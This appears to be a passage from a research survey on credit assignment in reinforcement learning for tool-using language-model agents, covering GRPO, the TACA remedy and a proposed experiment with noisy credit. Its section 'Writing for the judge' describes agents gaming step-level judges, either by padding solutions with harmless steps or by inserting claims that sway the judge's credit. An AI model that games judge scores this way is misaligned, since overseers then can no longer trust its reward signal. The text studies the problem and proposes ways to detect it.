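$$C_{\text{tool}}=\frac{M\sigma}{N}\,\big(\bar m^{+}-\bar m^{-}\big)$$

M is the number of turns, N is the number of generated tokens, and σ is the standard deviation of the scores. The total is negative exactly when incorrect runs contain more tool-call tokens per turn than correct runs, even if most runs are correct. Under ordinary GRPO, the corresponding total is proportional to the covariance between a run's number of tool-call tokens and its score, so it is negative when higher-scoring runs tend to contain fewer tool-call tokens.

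Two other effects make this worse. Agents tend to try again after a failed call, which adds calls to runs that are already going badly. Averaging over tokens gives long runs more influence, and this length weighting turned positive tool credit negative in 73.6% of batches.

Training can still encourage useful calls when their total credit is negative. Suppose the group succeeds 60% of the time, and after a failed call the agent succeeds 30% of the time if it tries again and 10% if it gives up. GRPO then gives these choices average credits of −0.3 and −0.5, so the update still makes trying again more likely relative to giving up. In a small sample, however, penalizing a well-formed call moves probability to whatever else the model might write, including malformed calls. That would fit the observed pattern of stable tool use and failing code.

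The proposed remedy, TACA, raises the average advantage of a group's tool-call tokens to zero whenever it is negative, by adding the same constant to each token's advantage. It also compares runs that used tools with runs that answered directly, and trains the model to reproduce calls from earlier successful runs. Average accuracy on six maths benchmarks rose from 28.6% to 33.2% with a 1.5-billion-parameter model and from 39.9% to 43.5% with a 3-billion-parameter model. Without the added constant, the smaller model reached 30.3%.

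The constant raises the credit for useful and useless calls alike, so it doesn't make the credit for any one call more accurate. It helped anyway, presumably because it kept the model making calls it could learn from.

### Writing for the judge

Once an agent trains on a judge's scores, it can raise them without doing better work. Zhang's survey describes PURE, a 2025 method for reasoning models, as a response to this problem. If the training method sums step scores, a model can offset an error by adding many safe steps. One bad step scoring 0.1 and nine harmless ones scoring 0.9 each total 8.2, while a sound solution of four steps scoring 0.9 each totals 3.6. PURE uses the lowest score among the remaining steps, which is 0.1 for the padded solution and 0.9 for the sound one.

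Keeping the total equal to the task score removes the incentive to add steps, but leaves some incentive to influence the judge. Suppose an agent ends a run by writing "this final check was decisive", and the judge moves credit from earlier steps to that one. The total stays the same, but the reward after the claim goes up, so training that counts only later rewards would reinforce the claim. The agent can then exploit the bias from the table of doors.

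There is little direct evidence that agents learn such claims from step credit. DRACO's agent judged its own runs more leniently as training went on, but that shows the judge getting weaker and doesn't show the agent writing to raise its scores. A direct test would check whether judge scores rise over the course of training while measured effects don't.

### Training with credit of known accuracy

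The closest existing tests deliberately varied feedback quality. RICOL still learned when only 70% of its simple messages were correct, and ReasoningBank's results changed little when its simulated judge's accuracy fell from 90% to 70%. Neither varied the numerical credit assigned to individual steps.

A decisive experiment would use an environment small enough for researchers to calculate true advantages, such as a text version of the key-and-door task with more rooms and more steps. They would recalculate the advantages after each update, because credit that was right for the old policy can be wrong for the new one. Each version of the training would receive one of these kinds of credit:

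- the true advantages
- the true advantages plus fresh random errors
- the true advantages plus errors of the same size that stay fixed for each action in each state
- the true advantages shuffled among the steps of a run
- the same credit for every step, as in GRPO

The credit would multiply the update directly, with the same overall scale in every version. The model, data, optimizer and number of runs would also be the same, as Zhang recommends for any fair comparison. If success varies by 3 points between training runs, detecting a 3-point difference between versions four times out of five takes about 16 runs per version.

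The derivations predict that fresh errors will slow learning, while fixed errors will teach the agent to prefer the worse of two actions wherever they reverse the actions' ranking. Repeating the experiment at several error sizes would show how accurate credit must be to beat GRPO. A final comparison would give GRPO extra runs that use as much compute as producing the credit, since those runs may improve the agent more than the credit does, even when the credit is accurate enough to help.
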